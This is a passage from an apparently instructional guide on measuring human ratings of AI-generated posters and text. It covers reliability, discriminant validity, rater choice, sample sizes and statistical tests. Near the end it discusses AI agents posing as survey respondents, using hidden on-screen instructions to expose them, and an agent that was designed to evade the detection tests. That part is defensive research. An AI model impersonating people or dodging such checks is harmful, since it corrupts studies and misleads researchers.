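Items that repeat one another also correlate strongly, so a high alpha can mean that some items are redundant. Stefana and colleagues recommend a mean correlation between 0.30 and 0.50, so 0.60 is slightly high. But with only three items, a mean correlation of 0.40 gives an alpha of 0.67, so only the upper end of their range gives an alpha of at least 0.70. They also recommend McDonald's omega, a similar measure that allows some items to load more strongly than others.

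Alpha can't show that the items measure only one construct. Suppose the three quality items have a mean correlation of 0.65 with each other and 0.35 with the intent items. If the team combined all six items, the mean correlation would be 0.46 and alpha would be 0.84, higher than for the intent items alone. Adding items can raise alpha even when the new items measure something else. Mangold and Hoffmann suggest calculating alpha as a next step for their questionnaire, but it has twelve items, only one per quality. A high alpha across all twelve would mean that answers rated high on one quality tended to be rated high on the others, as would happen if raters didn't distinguish between the qualities.

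### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) addresses discriminant validity directly. It compares the correlations between two constructs' items with the correlations within each construct. For constructs A and B,

HTMT = r̄(A,B) / √(r̄(A) × r̄(B))

Here r̄(A,B) is the mean correlation between an item for A and an item for B, and r̄(A) and r̄(B) are the mean correlations among each construct's own items. Random error in people's answers weakens all these correlations. The division roughly corrects for this, so the result estimates how strongly the constructs themselves correlate. A value near 1 means the answers barely distinguish the two constructs.

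| Invented poster data | Within the first construct | Within the second construct | Between the two | HTMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment and satisfaction | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 / √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.89 |
| Intent alignment and perceptual quality | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 / √(0.60 × 0.65) = 0.56 |

The usual limit for the ratio is 0.85, though some researchers accept 0.90. Because a sample gives only an estimate, it helps to check the uncertainty too. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which validates a questionnaire about organisations, requires a ratio below 0.85 and a 95% interval below 0.90, calculated by recomputing the ratio on 1,000 random resamples of the respondents. The ratio assumes that all the items for a construct are equally good indicators of it. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, consider this unlikely in most studies and propose a version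 that relaxes the assumption.

The correlation of 0.56 between intent and perceptual quality is low enough for the team to report the two scores separately. Participants who liked the look of their poster also tended to say that it was what they wanted, but the two judgements were far from identical.

The 0.89 for intent and satisfaction is a problem because an intent item correlates almost as strongly with the satisfaction items (0.58) as with the other intent items (0.60). The team shouldn't report that tool B improved intent alignment and satisfaction as two separate findings. It should first recalculate the ratio separately for each tool's users. If tool B is better in every way, combining the two groups makes all the constructs look more closely related than they are among people using the same tool.

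If the ratio stays high, the team should look at the correlations between individual items. People may be reading "This poster is what I want" as "I'm happy with this poster", in which case the team could rewrite the item and collect new data. It shouldn't just delete items until the ratio falls below 0.85, because the first item deleted might be "Something I want is missing from this poster", which captures a part of intent alignment that the other items don't. If rewriting doesn't help, the team can combine the two constructs into one score, call it general approval of the result, and rely on the written briefs to measure alignment.

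A ratio just under the limit also deserves a comment. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.82 between trust in a chatbot and beliefs about its privacy and security. It treats this as a pass but adds that the two may overlap when people use chatbots for emotional support.

### Known groups

People who get the poster they want are usually satisfied, so a high ratio doesn't prove that intent alignment and satisfaction are the same thing. A known-groups test creates or finds groups that should differ on a construct and checks whether their scores differ. For example, the team could have each participant rate two posters made with the same tool, one from their own brief and one from a stranger's. Ratings of intent alignment should be much lower for the stranger's poster, but ratings of perceptual quality should be about the same. If quality ratings fall too, the quality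 items are partly measuring intent alignment.

To separate intent alignment from satisfaction, the team could add a long delay before each picture for half the participants. The delay should lower their satisfaction with the session but have little effect on how well the posters match what they wanted. If the scores follow this pattern, they measure different things, even if they are usually correlated.

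A known-groups test can be easy to pass. Almost any question about fit would distinguish a participant's own poster from one made for a stranger's brass band, but the same question might not detect the smaller difference between tools A and B.

### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, October 2026) applies most of these checks to a new questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. The scale measures how far someone sees an AI system as sharing their values, goals and preferences after observing what it does. In the paper's example, a digital assistant that has its owner's past decisions, but not the values behind them, refuses a student's request for a thesis extension because the owner has refused similar requests before. The owner would have granted this one because the student had a family emergency.

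Hegemann and colleagues treat values as principles that guide a person across many situations, a broader idea than intent alignment, which concerns a single output. A participant could get exactly the jazz poster they wanted, so that intent alignment is high, and still give the tool a low score on part of the scale by denying that it can put itself in their shoes.

To build the scale, Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 items from questionnaires in 79 publications on topics such as teamwork and shared understanding between people and AI. A language model rewrote most of them as general statements, following examples that a researcher had edited. Removing duplicates, irrelevant items and items tied to one kind of system left 274. Seven experts then rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and Hegemann and colleagues kept the 106 that averaged above 2.5. This cut-off is lenient, since an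 item passes if four experts give it a 3 and three give it a 2. Two of the seven didn't rate themselves as expert in either scale development or AI alignment. Hegemann and colleagues report no interviews in which ordinary users explained their answers.

About 600 people from the United States and Britain each saw one of six scenarios, such as a self-driving car, a photo editor or a medical robot that enforces health goals against a patient's will. They rated all 106 items on a five-point scale. The researchers removed careless responses and analysed the remaining 518. Two standard rules for choosing the number of factors gave eight and six, but the researchers kept two because the explained variation dropped sharply after the second. They named the factors "value understanding", which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, and "value manifestation", which is whether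 its actions reflect this. They kept only the 15 items that loaded strongly on one factor and weakly on the other.

They tested this structure on a second sample of about 260 people and dropped two more items, one because it was nearly redundant and the other because its loading was only 0.27. The remaining 13 items fitted a two-factor model well (CFI 0.969, RMSEA 0.058), though these figures slightly overstate the fit because they used the same sample to choose which items to drop. The table lists the items in shortened form, with their loadings in this sample.

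| Factor | Item, about the system | Loading | In the short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Understands how its actions affect me | 0.79 | Yes |
| | Can put itself in my shoes | 0.78 | |
| | Understands things as a human would | 0.77 | |
| | Understands the world around us | 0.73 | Yes |
| | Is aware of the meaning in our interaction | 0.71 | |
| | Knows why I prefer a certain action | 0.70 | Yes |
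| | Has an identity similar to mine | 0.67 | |
| | Realised that we approached the goal differently | 0.47 | |
| Manifestation | Disappointed me in how it interpreted my input | 0.84 | |
| | Prefers an action that I reject | 0.84 | Yes |
| | Produced an outcome that missed my aim | 0.83 | |
| | Led me away from what I wanted | 0.80 | Yes |
| | Prefers a different outcome from the one I prefer | 0.69 | Yes |

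Alpha was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation. To test discriminant validity, 225 people also completed questionnaires about trust in automation, the creepiness of technology and general liking for technology. All the ratios were under 0.85, so the scale isn't just another measure of trust. The highest was 0.76, between manifestation and the part of the trust questionnaire about reliability and competence, which makes sense because both are about whether a system produces good results. The highest ratio between understanding and any part of the trust questionnaire was 0.65. Ratios with creepiness ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, and those with liking for technology were below 0.20.

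The known-groups test used 658 people and two pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a self-driving car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or took a risk. In the other, a travel assistant planned a budget trip to London, England, or mistakenly planned one to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For manifestation, d was 0.81 for the cars and 0.96 for the travel assistants, which are large effects. For understanding, d was 0.24 and 0.45.

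To score the scale, researchers reverse the five manifestation answers by subtracting each from 6, then average the items for each factor. The overall score is the average of the two factor scores, so each factor counts equally even though the factors have different numbers of items. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores. There are no norms yet, so a score of 3.8, for example, is useful only for comparing systems, conditions or points in time.

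A program searched for a shorter set of items that would reproduce the full scores and selected three per factor. The short scores correlate with the full ones at 0.98 for manifestation and 0.95 for understanding, partly because the same answers count towards both scores. With the short form, alpha fell to 0.84 and 0.79, and the difference in understanding between the two cars was no longer significant. The short form also omits the item about the outcome missing the user's aim, which is the only item that plainly judges the output. A team interested in intent alignment would do better to use the full set of manifestation items or write its own.

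Hegemann and colleagues list several limits. Participants mostly watched or read about a system instead of using it, so they gave it no instructions. That makes some answers hard to interpret, such as a viewer's rating of how the car interpreted "my input". All the participants were English speakers from two countries. The researchers tested the short form on the same data they used to create it. They recommend testing the scale with working systems and in other cultures, and testing the short form by itself.

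### Two factors or two directions of wording?

All eight understanding items are positive statements about the system, and all five manifestation items are negative. The split between the factors may therefore come partly from people responding differently to positive and negative statements. This is an inference from the items, and Hegemann and colleagues don't discuss it. Other questionnaires have had the same problem.

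The System Usability Scale, which has five positive and five negative statements, is the best-known case of questions forming separate factors because of their wording. In *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, Lewis and Sauro (2017) analysed 9,156 completed forms. In 2009, they had reported that the scale measured usability and learnability separately. With the larger dataset, that model fitted poorly (CFI 0.838), while a model that separated the positive items from the negative ones fitted much better (0.958). They concluded that the scale had two factors "but not in any interesting or useful way", and advised researchers to go back to a single score.

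An experiment gives stronger evidence that wording can cause such a split. In *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016) randomly assigned 1,266 students to four versions of a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. In the original, half the items were positive and half were reversed, and the two halves formed factors that correlated at only 0.56. In a version with every item worded positively, the same two groups of items correlated at 0.98. A researcher who used only the original version might have concluded that there were two kinds of enjoyment.

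People who tend to agree with statements could score high on understanding and low on manifestation in the value alignment scale. Someone who answers 4 to every item gets 4 for understanding but 2 for manifestation, because the manifestation items are reverse-scored. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that this pattern could mean that a system grasps what the user wants but can't act on it. Here it would only reflect the person's tendency to agree. Hegemann and colleagues removed people who gave long runs of identical answers, but that wouldn't catch a milder tendency to agree.

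The method of choosing items may have made the problem worse. A positive statement about outcomes, such as "The result was what I wanted", might load on one factor for its content and on the other for its wording. The rule against loading on two factors would then exclude it. One positive item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, did make it into the manifestation factor at first, but it later dropped out with a loading of 0.27. It may have failed because people watching a video can't influence the system's decisions, rather than because of its wording.

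Hegemann and colleagues don't report a ratio between the two factors or compare their model with a one-factor model. A rough calculation from their known-groups results suggests that the two scores correlate at about 0.3 to 0.4 within a scenario, if both vary by similar amounts. A correlation that low would easily pass a test of discriminant validity. But Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that wording alone can make items look much less related than they are, so passing wouldn't prove that the questions measure different things.

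The best evidence that the two groups of items measure different things is the known-groups test, in which the risky turn lowered manifestation scores over three times as much as understanding scores. If the items differed only in wording, the effects should have been similar, as they were in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of 1,485 people. Its twelve-item trust questionnaire split into seven positive "trust" items and five negative "distrust" items. Whether people saw a reliable or a faulty AI explained 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. The paper acknowledges that wording could explain the split, but argues that trust and distrust differ in theory and relate differently to people's moods. For value alignment, the unequal effects suggest that the two groups of items differ in content, though wording probably makes them look more separate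 than they are.

A better test would add negative understanding items, such as "The system misjudges how its actions affect me", and positive manifestation items, such as "The outcome was what I had aimed for". If the items still grouped by content rather than wording, that would be stronger evidence for the two factors. Researchers sometimes add a factor for negative wording to the model, as *Wording Effects and the Factor Structure* did with a questionnaire about anxiety and depression. With the current 13 items, this can't distinguish the effect of wording from that of content, because the negative wording factor would cover exactly the same five items as manifestation.

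The poster questionnaire avoids this problem, since each construct has two positive items and one negative. But the negative items may correlate with each other across constructs, which would weaken the correlations within each construct and raise the ratio. Stefana and colleagues advise caution about mixing the two directions for reasons like this. If the ratio between intent alignment and satisfaction is 0.89, the team should recalculate it using only the positive items. If the new ratio is well below 0.85, the negative items may be causing much of the overlap, and rewording them would be better than merging the constructs.

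## Choosing raters, sample sizes and statistical tests

The poster questionnaire is useful only if the right people answer it and there are enough of them to distinguish a real difference between the tools from chance. The team also needs an analysis that suits answers on a seven-point scale. These choices differ between participants, who each judge one poster of their own, and outside raters, who can each judge dozens.

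### The user, the expert and the crowd worker

The user has to rate effort, satisfaction and how well the output meets any wishes they never wrote down, since outsiders are poor at guessing what someone else wanted. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outside annotators labelled the emotions in posts that the writers had already labelled themselves. Agreement with the writers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), ranged from 0 to 0.45.

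*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, compares two automated raters. One plays the user and is given a full description of the user's needs, and the other judges the result from outside the conversation. Two human annotators, who like the outside judge hadn't seen the original task, agreed more with that judge. But the simulated user's ratings better separated successful outputs from failed ones. A simulated user is a weak substitute for a person, since its needs are written in advance, but the result suggests that outside raters can agree with each other and still miss what the user needed.

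A domain expert is the right rater when a judgement depends on knowledge that the user lacks. The poster participants know whether they got the mood they wanted, but a professional printer is more likely to know whether thin lettering will be legible on cheap paper. Experts are a worse choice for judging whether a poster appeals to the public, because their training changes what they look for.

Crowd workers are well suited to judging perceptual quality and making simple checks, such as whether the date is right. Bylinskii and colleagues advise researchers to consider whether crowd workers' answers represent those of a tool's intended users. The poster team could ask its outside raters how often they go to small concerts, then check whether regular concertgoers prefer different posters from the other raters.

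### How wording and screening changed the ratings

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani et al., 2023) shows how much ratings depend on the raters and the wording of the question. Of the 37 papers it surveyed, 20 included human evaluation. Eighteen of those reported the number of images or prompts tested, but only four reported the number of ratings per image, and none reported inter-rater agreement.

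The team then ran its own tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Raters judged 100 generated images and 100 real photographs, each with a caption, on five-point scales. One version of the task used typical, general labels, while the other described each answer more concretely. With the concrete version, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity, which is how real an image looks, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment with the caption. The fidelity question also differed between versions, because the general one asked about overall quality and the concrete one asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated. The alignment result is a fairer test of the labels, since both versions asked about the match with the caption.

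Screening the raters also made a difference. Every group in the table used the concrete wording.

| Who could take part | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Fidelity of generated images | Fidelity of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with over 5,000 completed tasks and at least 99% approval | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, living in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
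| The same, having also passed a three-question test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The location filter alone lowered the generated images' score by almost a full point. Screening rules can therefore matter more than the choice of model, which makes them important for a paper to report. The scores for real photographs suggest that the stricter groups were more accurate, though their higher agreement alone doesn't prove it. Careful raters should find photographs much more realistic than the generated images of the time, and the gap grew from 0.97 points in the first group to 1.93 among the Masters.

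Otani and colleagues then collected 15,000 ratings of real photographs and of images from four models, using 1,000 captions. The models ranked differently on the two questions. LAFITE came last on fidelity and second on alignment, while GLIDE came second on fidelity and last on alignment.

To see how many captions such a ranking needs, they repeatedly drew random subsets of different sizes and recalculated the scores. They report that a stable ranking took more than 500 samples, whereas many papers had used fewer than 100. They also say that more than 100 prompts were enough for consistent conclusions about these four models, and they don't reconcile the two figures. The number needed will depend on how close the models are. Stable Diffusion led on alignment by 0.62 points, but only 0.18 separated second place from third, and small subsets can easily reverse a gap that narrow.

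They also collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images. When they used only a few ratings per image, the generated images sometimes appeared to match their captions better than the real photographs did. They suggest a lead of more than half a point as a cautious threshold when ratings are scarce.

The models are long out of date, but the reporting problems are easy to avoid. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. The researchers hired 124 native-level English speakers through Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, to rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. Each person read ten conversations, one of which the researchers knew to be bad. Two extra items told people which answer to select. The researchers removed seven people who failed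 these checks or finished implausibly fast. They calculated in advance how many conversations they needed, and report the pay, the number of ratings per conversation and the reliability of each quality separately.

### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same output, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study. On an ordered scale, researchers usually weight the disagreements, so a 1 against a 7 counts more than a 6 against a 7. Alpha also works when different raters judge different outputs.

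An example from *BenchBench* (2026) shows why alpha and simple agreement can look so different. Two people checked 146 AI-written test questions for fatal flaws and agreed on 142 of them, or 97.3%, but alpha was only 0.32. At least one of them flagged five questions, so both must have flagged one question and only one of them flagged each of the other four. That makes six "flawed" ratings out of 292. Two ratings drawn at random would differ 4.04% of the time, and the raters actually differed on 2.74% of questions:

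α = 1 − 2.74 / 4.04 = 0.32

Almost all of the 97.3% agreement came from questions that neither person thought were flawed. Alpha is also unstable when faults are this rare. If both people had flagged one of the four disputed questions, alpha would have been 0.56. The poster team will have this problem with any checklist question that nearly every poster passes, and should report the raw counts alongside alpha.

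Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, that the question was vague, or that raters have different tastes. If raters disagree about whether the band's name is spelt correctly, somebody has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a poster is attractive, they may all be answering accurately. To distinguish carelessness from differences in taste, the team could ask the same raters about some of the same posters a week later. Careless raters will often contradict themselves, while raters with settled tastes will mostly repeat their answers.

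Otani and colleagues suggest that removing raters who agree poorly with the others would improve the annotations. This would probably help with ratings of spelling, but with ratings of attractiveness it could remove everyone with a minority taste. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and merge them into one before releasing the data. Nobody can then check whether raters disagreed because of error or taste. The poster team should publish every rating, with an anonymous code for each rater.

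Researchers should also calculate agreement before raters discuss their answers, because agreement after a discussion mostly reflects the discussion itself. For *KnowVis*, five people independently answered 288 yes-or-no questions about images. Their alpha was 0.766, and all five agreed on about 83% of the questions.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters give low scores to everything. Alpha counts a strict and a lenient rater as disagreeing even if they put the posters in exactly the same order. The many-facet Rasch model estimates this severity separately. For a rater choosing between neighbouring answers k − 1 and k, it assumes that

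log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − s − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k, θ is how much of the quality the poster has, δ is how hard the item is to agree with, s is the rater's severity and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to answer k. A poster has to be better to get the same mark from a stricter rater.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used this model to compare nine language models with people who had rated hate speech. The thresholds can also show when a scale is working badly. On one question, about violence, the language models agreed well (alpha 0.758), but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, which suggests that they weren't using the answers as five successive steps.

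The Rasch model can distinguish a strict rater from a bad batch of posters only if raters score some of the same posters. A simpler precaution is to give every outside rater the same number of posters from each tool. A rater who is a point too strict then lowers both tools' averages equally.

Low reliability estimates can be wrongly blamed on differences in how strictly raters score. Müller and colleagues found that a simple statistical model put the reliability of most qualities at zero, while a model that adjusted for each rater put the reliability of perceived accuracy at 0.30. They attribute the zeros to strict and lenient raters. But alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, and it was 0.28 on the same ratings, so the zeros look more like a failure to fit the simple model.

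When participants rate only their own posters, a low score could come from a strict rater or a poor poster. Randomly assigning participants to tools should spread strict raters fairly evenly between the tools. The team could also show every participant the same stranger's brief and poster, ask how well the poster matches the brief, and use the answers to adjust for how strict each participant is.

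### Averaging several raters

If raters' errors are independent, averaging cancels some of them out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of a single rating:

rₖ = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

In Müller and colleagues' study, r was 0.30 for perceived accuracy. The formula gives 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68 with five raters and 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81 with ten. The researchers estimated 0.69 for their average of about five raters. The r for how human the recommender seemed was only 0.12.

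| Number of raters | Perceived accuracy (r = 0.30) | Humanness (r = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The first few extra raters help most. Five raters may be enough for one quality and far too few for another, so the team should estimate r in a pilot for each question.

Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as mistaking deliberate scuff marks for damage. Where raters differ in taste, the average reliably estimates how popular a poster is, which may not be what the researcher wants to know.

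The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable, each giving a noisy measurement of the same thing. First-person ratings of intent alignment violate this assumption because each poster has only one owner. Averaging in nine strangers' ratings would make the score mostly guesses about what the owner wanted. Averaging across 64 participants makes the tool's score more precise, but not the score for any one poster.

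To make the score for one poster more reliable, the same person has to answer several items or answer again a few days later. Cronbach's alpha uses the Spearman–Brown formula with items in place of raters, so the three intent items, with a mean correlation of 0.60, have the reliability of 0.82 calculated earlier.

### How many participants the poster study needs

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. An effect size d of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary among people using the same tool. If the standard deviation is 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, the difference is 0.7 points.

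The team also has to accept some risk of error. By convention, it allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, which statisticians call a power of 80%. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of people per tool is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 63

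Because the team has to estimate the spread from its own data, a small correction brings this to 64 people per tool, or 128 in total. Wen and colleagues' study has the same sample size, which fits d = 0.5, although the paper writes it as f = 0.5, a different measure. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of d, detecting a difference half as large takes about 250 people per tool.

The poster questionnaire has four outcomes, and each test adds a chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by four and require a p-value below 0.0125 for each outcome. The 1.96 then becomes 2.50, and the team needs about 90 people per tool. If the team keeps 64 per tool, power for each outcome drops to a little over 60%. It could instead name perceived intent alignment as the main outcome before collecting any data, test that at 5%, and treat the other three as exploratory.

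Unreliable scores raise the required sample sizes further. Random error widens the spread of scores, so a true difference of half a standard deviation looks smaller in the observed scores. With a reliability of 0.82, the required 64 rises to nearly 80.

Comparisons between two outputs need a different calculation. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate rule for 90% power:

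n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the share of comparisons that the better model wins, leaving out ties. If the better model wins 56% of the time, detecting the difference takes about 731 comparisons. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 comparisons on a public ranking site, 17.6% were within ten percentage points of an even split, so they needed more than 250 comparisons, often many more. Lee points out that a study may find no significant difference because it was too small, which doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

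Lee recommends estimating p from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. This is risky because if one model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The team would do better to decide what margin would matter in practice and choose a sample size that can detect it.

### Averages, ranks and ordered answers

Averages such as the mean opinion score hide disagreement, and the usual tests can miss it too. If all 64 users of tool A answer 4 to "This poster is what I want", while half of tool B's users answer 1 and half answer 7, both tools average 4. A t-test would find no difference because it compares averages. A rank test would also find none, because a tool B user is as likely to score above a tool A user as below. The team should plot how many people chose each answer before running any tests.

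A t-test also treats the steps of the scale as equal. People may move easily from 4 to 5 but save 7 for a poster they can't fault, so the step from 6 to 7 could mean much more than the step from 4 to 5. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) examined 94 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of 527 tests on ordered answers, 319 assumed equal steps. These included 154 tests of kinds that researchers often choose in order to avoid assumptions about the data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, relies on equal steps because it subtracts one answer from another before ranking the differences.

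The Mann–Whitney test, which Wen and colleagues used, avoids this assumption. It ranks all the answers together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It doesn't use the distances between answers, and it can't account for one rater judging many posters.

An ordinal model assumes that each person has an unobservable opinion on a continuous scale. The person answers 1 if the opinion falls below a first cutpoint, 2 if it falls between the first and the second, and so on. The cutpoints are estimated from the data, so the distances between them can differ. In Syiem and Velloso's example, 10% of people answer 1 and 15% answer 2. In a standard normal distribution, 10% of values are below −1.28 and 25% are below −0.67, so those are the first two cutpoints. If tool B raises opinions by half a standard deviation, about 4% of its users should answer 1 and 8% should answer 2. In practice,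 a program estimates the cutpoints and the effect of the tool together from everyone's answers.

A mixed model adds an adjustment for each rater and each poster:

opinion = effect of the tool + rater's leniency + poster's quality + random variation

An ordinal mixed model treats the raters and posters as samples from larger populations and includes the cutpoints between ratings. It is harder to fit and explain than the other tests, and the basic version detects only an overall shift in opinion. It would miss the split between 1s and 7s unless the team also let the spread differ between tools.

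| Method | What it compares | Where it suits the poster study |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | Average scores | Participants' averages over the three items for a construct |
| Mann–Whitney test | How often someone in one group outscores someone in the other | One item, with one answer per participant |
| Ordinal mixed model | Opinions behind the answers, after allowing for raters and posters | Outside raters who each judge many posters |

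Statisticians still disagree about the first row. Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement that researchers shouldn't run t-tests on single items, but disagreement about whether to run them on averages of several items. The team could run both a t-test and an ordinal model on the intent items. If the results differ, the plot of the answers will usually show why.

### Treating the posters as a sample

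To draw conclusions about a tool, a team has to treat the outputs being rated as a sample of what the tool produces. If a thousand people compare one poster from tool A with one from tool B, the team will know precisely which of those two posters people prefer, but almost nothing about the tools, because a different pair might have produced the opposite preference.

Suppose ten outside raters judge each of the 64 posters from tool A. That gives 640 ratings, but ratings of the same poster resemble each other. With a single-rating reliability of 0.30, differences between posters account for 30% of the variation and everything else for 70%. If a fresh set of raters judges each poster, the variance of the tool's average, in units of the variance of a single rating, is

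(0.30 + 0.70 / 10) / 64 = 0.0058

An analysis that treated all 640 ratings as independent would give a variance of 1 / 640 = 0.0016. Its margin of error would be about half what it should be, so some chance differences would look significant. Even an unlimited number of raters would only reduce the variance to 0.30 / 64 = 0.0047, while doubling the number of posters would halve the variance.

Raters are a sample as well, and when the same people judge many posters, their habits affect all of those ratings. Pandita and colleagues used real safety ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which they had made slightly worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. In a second dataset, where people rated comments in batches of 20, several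 measures needed five times as many ratings to reach significance once the analysis accounted for the batches.

A mixed model handles both problems if it adjusts for posters and raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends such models for human ratings and uses them to plan studies. Researchers use earlier data to estimate how much raters and outputs vary, then simulate many studies of a given size and count how many detect the difference.

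The posters also have to be a fair sample. Bylinskii and colleagues advise choosing outputs at random instead of by hand, hiding which method made each one, and shuffling the order. To avoid hand-picking, the poster study should use every participant's final poster, regardless of how it looks.

### Inattentive people and AI respondents

Raters paid per task have a reason to hurry. Checks like those Müller and colleagues used catch many who click at random, but *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to catch human error. Language models can follow an instruction to select "disagree" at least as well as a tired rater can.

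The best current estimate of the problem comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents that can operate a web browser and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and hardly any people. The researchers then ran the survey on seven recruitment platforms and counted respondents who failed at least one of those five tests. On Prolific, 6.0% did, as did 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% of workers recruited from MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. MTurk, where Otani and colleagues recruited their raters, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

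These rates aren't exact counts of AI agents, because a person who pastes in an answer can fail the tests too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people using AI to write their answers. In mid-2025, they flagged 8% of about 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of about 50 on MTurk. They could not confirm which answers AI had written.

Some researchers think the danger is overstated. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain an account on a recruitment platform without human involvement. They argue that studies demonstrating the first two provide little evidence of the third. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal they wrote to rejected the letter, but the distinction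 is useful. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support their argument. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance was never caught, but each survey cost it $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

Participants who get help from a chatbot may be the bigger worry for the poster team. A chatbot can easily write five plausible requirements for a jazz poster, but the participant may not want any of them, and the brief would then be useless as a record of what they wanted. The team can use several defences, but none is enough alone.

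- **Recording how people type.** Unnatural typing was the most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study. Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. One copy or paste proves little, since 31% of their respondents did it at least once.
- **Asking people not to use AI.** When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they flagged nobody, though a drop from 8% among 50 people is only four cases.
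- **Hidden instructions and very hard questions.** Text that is invisible on screen can tell an AI agent to give an odd answer, and questions that few people could answer can expose one that knows too much. A screen reader may read hidden text aloud, so the team shouldn't exclude anyone on this test alone.

Blocking copy and paste is less promising. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Flagging fast responses won't catch AI users either, since suspected AI users tended to take longer than everyone else. Software that analyses only the text is also becoming less reliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that it easily detected simple AI answers but did little better than chance with agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural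 clues worked better.

The team should write its exclusion rules before looking at results, and report how many people it excluded and why. It should apply these rules to the written brief, which everyone completes before learning which tool they will use. Tool A requires much more typing than tool B, so a typing test during the task would remove more of tool A's users, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

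## How one quality of an output sways ratings of another

Even real, attentive raters can give misleading answers. Someone who finds a poster beautiful may also rate it as close to the brief without noticing that the date is missing. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which makes ratings of supposedly separate qualities rise and fall together. He was writing about ratings of people, but the effect can also occur with pictures and text. If it does, a tool that only makes posters prettier will also seem to follow the brief better.

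### Why two ratings rise together

Suppose outside raters score posters on their looks and on how well they match the brief, and the two scores correlate at 0.6. The two qualities may occur together, since a better image model might both draw cleaner hands and follow instructions more closely. Raters' impressions of one quality may also affect how they rate the other, which is called the halo effect. Or the questions may overlap in meaning, so that a rater who thinks "fits the brief" includes looking professional counts the poster's looks in both scores. A high heterotrait-monotrait ratio shows that the two scores are hard to tell apart, but it does not show which of these explanations is correct.

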